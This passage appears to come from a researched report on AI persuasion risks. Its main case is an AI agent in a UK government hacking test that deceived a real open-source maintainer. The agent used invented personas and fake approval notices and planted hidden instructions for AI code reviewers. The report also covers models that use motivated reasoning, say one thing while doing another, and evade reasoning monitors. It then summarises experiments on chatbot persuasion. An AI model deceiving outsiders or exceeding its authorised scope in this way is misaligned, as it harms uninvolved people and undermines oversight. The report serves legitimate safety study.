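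The agents also resisted some attacks. Ash refused to forge an email's sender address, even when Shapira presented the task as a harmless exercise, and it refused to broadcast a disguised malicious message to other agents. Both requests looked like well-known attacks, while the false emergency looked like an urgent order from the owner. Ash's refusals seem to have depended more on how a request looked than on how much harm it could do.

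The agents in the study also rarely took the initiative, and usually asked people for detailed instructions even after being told to act autonomously. That makes an unprompted attack by an OpenClaw agent somewhat more surprising. But Rathbun's operator had told it to set reminders for almost everything and to answer people without asking first, which may have been enough to make it act on its own.

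## Fake accounts in a UK government test

A case from July 2026 is much better documented than MJ Rathbun's, where outsiders have only an anonymous operator's account of the agent's instructions. The operator this time was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government laboratory that tests new AI models for dangerous abilities, and it kept the transcripts. AISI was running agents through a hacking exercise when one of them tried to get malicious code into a real project on GitHub. The agent needed a maintainer's approval and tried to get it by writing as several invented people.

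### A hacking exercise with the internet switched on

AISI described the exercise a week later in its *Incident Report*. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs it found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond what the test allowed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent.

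AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking activity in the public versions of the models. The agents did not break out of anything. Some of the prompts also mistakenly prohibited the intended way into the network.

On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. They stopped every run within an hour, then reviewed more than 212,000 messages to find out what the agents had done.

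### How the agent tried to win over a maintainer

The worst run lasted 34.5 hours and was based on a mistake. Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* reports that Mythos 5 searched the internet for words connected with the fictional network, and chance matches led it to two developers who had nothing to do with AISI. It concluded that a machine in the exercise would install the next release of their software, and that it could therefore enter the network by getting its own code into that release. This is a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software to reach the people who use it. Because a maintainer had to approve the code, much of the attack was social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring a person into giving access or approval they should refuse.

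The agent first looked up both developers' recent work and collected their email addresses. It opened several GitHub accounts under invented names and used one to submit what looked like a crash fix but contained hidden malicious code. It told the maintainer that it had checked the change and thought it was ready to accept.

The agent also emailed both maintainers while posing as made-up people, according to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes. It sent five file transfers under false names. Two carried malicious files, according to Gooding, and the rest came with appeals to accept the change and publish it. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened them. The agent also tried to deceive software, leaving hidden instructions for AI coding assistants and a fake automated notice that the change already had approval.

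A stranger then warned publicly on the project's page that the change contained malware. Reuters (2026) identified him as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, and checked his story against archived messages and emails. The agent replied from miraholt31, the account that had submitted the change, and insisted that the code was harmless. It then wrote as Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, who said she had reviewed the code herself and found nothing wrong. The agent used the first account to thank Brandt for the "independent verification". A summary of the model's reasoning shows that it planned to post Brandt's comment a few minutes after the first reply "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

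When denial failed, the agent called the malicious code an "honest mistake" and appeared to fix it while trying to put it back, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

The agent mainly supplied false evidence about who was speaking and how many people agreed, which busy volunteers tend to rely on. It argued very little about the code itself. It used its invented people to try to prevent a refusal, whereas MJ Rathbun had attacked matplotlib's maintainer after one.

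AISI said it had never before seen unprompted deception this severe against a real person. In the preceding weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had broken into real systems during tests, but The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* notes that neither incident involved lying to people. The evaluation organisation METR had documented earlier cases of deception, in which models deceived automated graders.

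### The stranger who noticed

In its summary, AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code. According to Reuters' reconstruction, the maintainer rejected it only after Demir's warning, and Demir was involved largely by luck. After more than 20 rejections for internships, he was looking for projects to help with so that his GitHub profile would impress employers. Gooding reports that the user who raised the alarm had run the code only in an isolated environment, so the agent briefly controlled that environment and nothing else.

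Demir told Reuters that the fake accounts' replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly, but he held firm after checking his suspicions with Anthropic's Claude chatbot. He had assumed he was dealing with a person, because he didn't think an AI could lie to real developers.

One refusal is poor evidence of how persuasive Mythos 5 is, because the maintainer could rely on a specific public warning and nobody knows what would have happened without it. AISI thinks that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

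The incident is also a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use, where the filters are on and few tasks are hacking exercises. AISI says it can't estimate that frequency from so few events under such specific conditions. Even the rate of nine runs in 43 is unreliable, because the runs influenced one another. Agents in supposedly separate runs came across each other's accounts and messages on GitHub, and some reused them or left instructions for the next agent. When GitHub suspended one of these accounts, Mythos 5 appealed while posing as a human.

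### Why it lied to people outside the test

The agent was trying to solve the exercise throughout. XenoSpectrum reports that it tried permitted methods first and failed. The faulty prompt made success by permitted means look impossible. Gooding reports that both of the most serious Mythos 5 runs had this fault. In 7 of the 10 Mythos 5 runs with faulty prompts, the agent attacked the route that the prompt had ruled out. AISI accepts that near-impossible tasks probably push models towards breaking rules, but the error can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents in some runs overstepped even with correct instructions.

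AISI also points to the agent's persistence, which the prompt encouraged with the advice "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work" and a suggestion to try different methods. The prompt contained no instruction to leave outsiders alone. AISI had not told the agents which uses of the internet were forbidden or that they must not deceive people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as people intend, needed these instructions.

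Under these conditions, an agent can lie without any separate motive to deceive. This agent had a goal, the only way it could see to reach it required a person's approval, and an honest request to install malware would have failed. AISI therefore describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. The incident is a real and more serious version of the restaurant agent that Jones and Bergen imagined.

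Commentators disagree about how worrying the incidents are. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who sees an old problem of systems finding shortcuts that their designers didn't intend. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says, adding that people who talk of an AI going rogue overlook the human decisions that made it possible. Willison likewise found the attacks unsurprising once he knew that the internet was open and the filters were off. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, takes the incidents extremely seriously. He says that agents from several developers keep choosing routes that nobody authorised, even though their makers have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent it.

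Mitchell's account explains the hacking well, but the choice of victim less well. A human contestant would know without a written rule that a hacking competition doesn't permit attacks on an uninvolved volunteer. But the agent might have had an excuse if it believed the maintainer was part of the exercise. In August AISI could not say whether the agent had believed this, and much of the follow-up work was about this question.

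### Replaying the attack with better information

AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Anthropic also reviewed the other eight Mythos 5 runs that had gone out of bounds. According to XenoSpectrum, the review's findings included a fake payment confirmation page for spreading malware and five runs in which the model tried to plant instructions for AI code reviewers.

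In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI tested what the agent would have done with better information. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change, then let the model continue. A simulator without internet access generated the responses, so no real person received anything.

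The agent's summary had called the maintainers "personas", and the researchers replaced this with "people" in every replay. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that one maintainer's account was much older than the exercise, that both maintainers were outside the authorised targets, and that the attack would have consequences for real people. They also clarified that the attack couldn't help, because nothing in the test network used the software. With all 16 clarifications included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays.

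The researchers next added a section that told the model outright not to attack, and attacks fell to 3 in 25 replays. That was a large drop, whereas facts about the victim had made no measurable difference. Three attacks are still a lot after such a plain order, though with only 25 replays the true rate could be anywhere between about 3% and 31%.

These numbers may be higher because the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, and because the edited summary still listed the attack among its next steps, which left the model with contradictory notes. The replays also began after the agent had opened its account and posted its first bait, so they measured whether Mythos 5 would abandon an attack, which may be harder than not starting one. This fits XenoSpectrum's account of the October findings, in which recognising the harm early made attacks less likely, but models almost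 never stopped once they had begun.

### What the models said and what they did

Järviniemi and colleagues also stopped the model at the same point and asked it about the situation. About four clarifications in the summary were enough for Mythos 5 to say, more often than not, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked when it was left to continue from the same summary. Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed this gap between what they said and what they did, and the seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued the attack. The size of the gap depends on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

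The model may not consider harm during the task, although it seems to disregard it knowingly. A direct question makes the model consider harm, but nothing in the task does. In the replays where models attacked, they mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they can't confirm this without knowing how Anthropic trained the model.

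Mythos 5 also reasoned badly in a consistent direction, so inattention is only part of the explanation. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it argued in 90% of its answers that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant showed the project was planted bait, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 17% it argued that a genuine competition would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the target couldn't be an outsider. In 12% it took the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were fake. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The longer Mythos 5 spent on the attack, the more often it reached that conclusion, although most of what it observed along the way suggested the maintainer was real.

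The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion that would let the model finish its task shapes how it treats the evidence. This only partly answers the question left open in August. Mythos 5 often said that its victim was simulated, but it had no good grounds for saying so, and correcting the belief would probably not have stopped it.

This also makes agents harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. In a similar incident during one of Anthropic's tests, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because its reasoning made the attack sound legitimate.

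At one point in the original run, the smaller model that summarises Mythos 5's reasoning refused to help with social engineering. AISI took this as support for the view that the reasoning was deceptive. The refusal deserves less weight as evidence because similar ones seem to be common when agents work on tasks like this, appearing in 15% to 45% of the replay transcripts, depending on the model.

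### Better training or a recognised test

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 was unusual by running eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, several times each. Every run started with notes on earlier failed attempts. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and looked at the reasons it gave when it didn't.

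| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
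| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to a single run in 300 for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5's clean record is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when an attack looked impractical, and a more capable model would meet fewer obstacles. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low, since most of its runs hit a length limit before they were due to end.

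Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to its models' improvement, XenoSpectrum reports. AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test. Mythos 5's outputs mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, while those of the later Anthropic models mentioned one far more often.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. A model has a reason to behave if it thinks someone is judging its conduct, but it may see no harm in attacking if it thinks its whole environment is fake. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% rate may overstate how often it would attack a real maintainer. But it might also mistake a real maintainer for a fake one, as Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend taking bad behaviour in tests seriously even when the model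 says it is in a simulation.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic found the model's awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of its audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema adds that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

Changing whether a model believes it is being tested can show how much that belief affects its behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this on a small scale with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same sentence reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. If Mythos 5.1 is like Fable 5.1 in this respect, test awareness alone is unlikely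 to explain such a large improvement. This inference is weak because peralice calls the results very tentative and cheating on a task isn't the same as attacking a stranger. For the 5.2 models, good behaviour in a test they can recognise is clearly weaker evidence.

Whatever the answer, AISI staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during the test.

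## Experiments on what one conversation can change

The UK test depended on one maintainer's decision, but measuring how persuasive AI systems are in general requires randomised experiments with thousands of people. Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at AISI and the University of Oxford, and colleagues have run the largest ones. They pay participants, so their experiments measure how persuasive a chatbot is but not how many people it could draw into a conversation.

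### Nine minutes of politics

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked about politics with one of 19 language models between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers used 707 positions from the left and the right, so the results don't depend on a few easy topics. Averaged over all versions of the chatbot, agreement after the conversation was 9.4 points higher than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

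Some participants only read a 200-word argument. The text raised agreement by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did, and conversations with the same models raised it by 2.9 and 3.6 points more than the text did. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the conversations were 41% and 52% more persuasive, but the first percentage doesn't fit, because 2.9 is 48% of 6.1. A conversation usually contains far more text than a 200-word message, which may account for some of the gain. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that neither tailored messages nor an interactive exchange was clearly more persuasive than one generic message, but that study was smaller and could more easily have missed a difference of three points.

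A month later, people who had talked with GPT-4o still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift. The effect in Chen's earlier experiment on college fees had faded at a similar rate.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, also tested whether a conversation could change people's views of candidates, using the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with a model that supported one of the top two candidates. Science News reports in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that chatbots arguing for Trump moved Harris voters toward him, and vice versa. The shifts were larger than researchers usually find for video adverts, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

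The advert figures came from other experiments with different participants, so *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared adverts and chatbots directly. A campaign video raised support by 13.5 percentage points for letting immigrants without legal status pay lower college fees, and a chatbot raised it by 20.3. Unlike the British figures, these measure the share of people who support the policy. The comparison favours the chatbot because it typically wrote more than 600 words over seven turns, while the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds. An advert can also reach people who would never agree to a conversation.

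The main objection to applying these results to ordinary life is that everyone in the experiments had agreed to take part in a survey, nearly always for money. In the *Levers* experiments, participants earned their fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes, so they evidently didn't mind the conversation once it had begun. That doesn't show whether they would have started one unpaid. Hackenburg and colleagues call the difficulty of getting people to sustain such discussions a critical bottleneck, and the low response to Chen's advertisement on Meta supports this. In the election experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. Two covert experiments, one that lasted eight weeks and one on the discussion site Reddit, came closer to everyday conditions.

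### More facts, less accuracy

The *Levers* team varied the models, their training and their instructions to find out what makes a chatbot more persuasive. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a gain of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used in initial training. But two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The most likely cause is the further training that OpenAI gave the later version.

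The researchers also did further training themselves, using 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a copy of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two freely available Llama models and brought the smaller one roughly level with the older GPT-4o. It added only 0.6 points for the leading commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build a highly persuasive chatbot and get round AI companies' safeguards. However, their own chatbot relied on a customised GPT-4o running at OpenAI to pick its replies, so somebody would first have to build a free substitute for that model.

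Using personal data to tailor political messages, which has worried many people since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, had an even smaller effect. The researchers gave models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also nine facts such as age, gender and party. This added 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point.

The model's instructions mattered more. The researchers compared seven theories of persuasion with the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can", which produced a shift of 8.3 points. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Two techniques that campaigners and psychologists value did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which fits the argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and trades personal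 stories.

To see why facts helped, the researchers counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across the whole design, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

An automated checker rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The more persuasive versions were generally less accurate. When the later version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with every persuasive feature at once would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

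The false claims may be a side effect, because a model that has to keep producing evidence may run out of good evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive. The test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The better evidence is that, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive.

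Asking for facts doesn't make every model more persuasive. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction in their 2026 comparison and found no overall benefit. It raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Across 4,790 conversations, they also found no association between how prominently a chatbot used sources and numbers and how much opinions changed. They rated prominence on a five-step scale and did not count claims, so the two studies' findings don't necessarily contradict each other. Opinion change was most strongly associated with the chatbot suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative. The opinion change may have led to the suggestion, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest an action to someone who already sounds convinced.

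### Debating champions against AI

The finding about facts suggested that AI might beat even the best human persuaders, because it can produce evidence much faster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not learn whether their partner was a person or an AI. The opinion experiments covered ten British policy questions, and the models were instructed to argue using facts.

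There were four groups of human persuaders. The first was 132 people recruited online, and the second was the 87 best performers from a three-week persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The third was 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and included four world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000 as well as a bonus for each conversation. The fourth was 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each.

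| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

These leads compare each group with the AI's average over three experiments. In the debaters' first experiment, the AI did slightly better than that average and led them by 6.0 points.

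Even the most persuasive human, a debater who had been coached, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with an AI came to support it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

For the coaching, 43 debaters returned for two four-hour sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. More training might have helped more, since eight hours is a short time to change a style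 that takes years to learn.

The AI's lead had shrunk by September 2026, when the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again, usually about ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining effect suggests that participants hadn't merely been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But because most of the effect faded, a campaign that relied on a single conversation would do best to hold it just before the vote.

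### Why slowing the AI produced a tie

Without constraints, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI answered almost at once with 294 words. The researchers therefore tested a version of the AI that waited about as long as a debater and wrote messages of about the same length. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

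The researchers assigned participants at random to the fast or the slow AI, so they could be fairly sure that the limits caused the drop of 4.2 points. The AI argued about as well as a trained debater when length and speed were equal. If its lead had come from a deeper insight into people, it should have kept at least part of that lead when it wrote less.

The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered. Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains the effect. The fast AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slow one about 12. Participants said they learned less from the slow AI and found its arguments weaker, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims also predicted persuasive effect very closely. Once the researchers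 adjusted for this number, they no longer found a clear difference in persuasive effect between humans and AI.

The debaters' figures fit this explanation less well. An increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that coaching took them from about 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5. The slow AI made more than twice as many but only tied with them. If claims from either side were equally persuasive, the AI should have won by a few points. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or had some other strength that made up for making fewer.

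A fast AI conversation contained roughly 1,900 words from the AI (294 for each of 6.5 turns), and a slow one about 350. The fast conversations gained another 4.2 points with more than five times as much text. Volume is the best-supported explanation of the AI's lead, but the evidence that claims in particular are responsible is still only a correlation, and the results of Chen and colleagues suggest that this correlation varies between models.

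Participants did little to filter out false claims. Whether they felt the persuader had lied to them was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

If volume is the cause, the AI's advantage should be smaller wherever it can't deliver long messages instantly. In speech, for example, 294 words take about two minutes at an ordinary speed, and the listener can interrupt, but the team has not yet tested this. The rules may also have held the humans back, because copying and pasting was banned to keep out AI text, and a real campaigner can paste in prepared answers. All the persuaders were strangers to the people they wrote to, so the contest did not test persuasion by friends, doctors or anyone else with an existing relationship. It establishes that AI beats experts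 in text chats with willing strangers, not that AI is superhuman at persuasion in general.

### Money and signatures

Changing people's opinions may not be enough to get them to donate or help, so the contest's last experiment used real money. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation with one of them or with Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. On average, those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than people who had talked about something else, and those who talked with Claude gave 21.3 pence more.

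The researchers instructed the AI to describe what a small donation achieves, a strategy that had worked in their earlier research. The canvassers had to communicate with strangers by typing, which is probably not how they had raised most of that £824,297. When participants got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, the researchers found no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

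A pound is also a small sum to give away, especially when it has just arrived as a bonus. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested a slightly more personal request in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate page, agreed to receive updates from the organisation, and submitted the form. The conversations took about seven minutes.

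People who had talked with a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition in the first experiment (September 2025) and 19.7 points more likely in the second (March 2026). The second experiment used newer models, but also different strategies and some different petitions, so the increase is not good evidence that AI had become more persuasive. The researchers had told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, and explained this to participants afterwards. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum view manipulation as hidden influence, and at least some of these conversations would count as that.

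Signing a petition took about a minute, and the effect was much smaller on a task that took more effort. Participants in the first experiment could earn money for the petition's organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked with the persuasive AI made an average of 2.3 extra clicks, and this gain was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded one petition, on child poverty. These experiments do not show that a chatbot can get people to do something expensive, tiring or risky.

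### Recruiting people who already agree

Hackenburg and colleagues did not find that the chatbots that changed opinions most also collected the most signatures. In their first experiment, which compared 15 combinations of model and instruction, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. In the second, which compared eight strategies, the correlation was 0.18.

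Those numbers are weaker evidence than they look. With so few groups, a correlation is so imprecise that even a fairly strong true relationship could produce results near zero. The comparison is also between strategies, not individuals, so the people who changed their minds may still have been the ones who signed.

But other results support the same conclusion. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. Mixing all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7. In both experiments, the conversations from which participants said they learned the most changed opinions more but did not produce more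 signatures.

Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition at the start, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. Political scientists make a similar distinction between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. Someone who already wants to ban a technology has little room to agree more, but may never have acted on that view.

This matters for recruitment, one of the four routes to harm. An AI system trying to get people to act can look for those who already share the stated aim and give them a specific request and a reason to act now, without having to convert anyone. Supplying large numbers of facts, the AI's clearest advantage over human experts, seems to matter little for this. Opinion surveys could also miss the danger, because supporters who start to act may show no change in their views.

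To get 200 people to act who would not otherwise have done so, an agent would need about 1,000 conversations at the rate in the second experiment. If only 0.9% of the people it reached took part in a conversation, as with Chen's advertisement on Meta, it would have to reach roughly 110,000 people. An agent that wrote only to known sympathisers would probably need to reach far fewer people, because sympathisers may be more willing to reply and easier to mobilise.

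That sum covers only actions about as easy as signing a petition. The petitions were legal and public, and came from established organisations such as Save the Children and the Woodland Trust, so participants had little reason to suspect a trap. An errand for an unknown contact would raise more suspicion, and a request to break the law would put many people off at once. But a recruiter can start with something harmless and ask for a little more each time. The commitment strategy did something similar within a single conversation, but the experiments did not test it over weeks or with growing risks.

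### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Political questions usually have some good evidence on both sides, so conspiracy theories are a harder test of whether AI can persuade people of things that aren't true. An earlier experiment had shown that GPT-4 could lower belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans that tested whether models could also raise it. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory.

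| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Change when it argued against (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The experiments had no control group, because earlier ones had found almost no change among people who talked with the AI about something else. Without the accuracy instruction, promoting a theory worked about as well on average as debunking it. Debunking produced more large changes. With the first model in the table, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when it debunked the theory, compared with 7% when it promoted the theory. But participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative when it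 promoted the theory. Standard GPT-4o also argued for the theories as readily as the version without safeguards.

Belief again predicted action poorly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. Debunking cut the share who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 raised it by only about 9 points when they argued for the theory, and those increases could be due to chance. People may hold back from sharing a doubtful claim because they worry about their reputation or want to be surer of it first. However, the experiment measured only stated intentions, and nobody published the posts. A recruiter looking for a few committed believers also would not need most people to share anything.

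The accuracy instruction cut the misleading effect by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as strong as before. The misleading effect fell partly because GPT-4o did not really argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the effect of the standard version.

This seems to conflict with the *Levers* finding that false claims were no more persuasive than true ones. A likely explanation is that a model can find plenty of true facts for either side of a dispute about taxes but few for the claim that the moon landing was fake, so forbidding lies mainly weakens arguments for false claims. The remaining 4.6 points came largely from true facts arranged to mislead, which checking each claim separately would not catch.

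Corrections worked very well under ideal conditions. After the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory learned that the AI had misled them, and the AI then rebutted its own false claims in a second conversation. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Outside an experiment, few people would get an immediate, personal correction from the same source that had deceived them.

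Warnings can also reduce persuasion, even when the AI is correcting a mistake. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. A short message that the model was politically biased against their side made it less persuasive, and so helped to protect a false belief. Merely labelling a message as AI-written does not seem to make it less persuasive, according to research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

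The most effective safeguard in the conspiracy experiments was a model that declined to mislead. Like the other models in the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 was allowed to invent evidence, but it argued for the conspiracy theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Much more often it argued against the theory, and average belief fell by 14 points. Costello and colleagues take this as proof that developers can build a capable model that favours accurate beliefs. But Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied at least 88% of the time in the same experiment, so anyone who wanted to spread a conspiracy theory could have used one of them.

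## Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot

In the experiments described so far, researchers mostly chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting closer to ordinary life. They gave people an AI assistant for everyday tasks and had it covertly argue one side of a policy question whenever there was an opportunity in conversation.

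### An assistant with a hidden instruction

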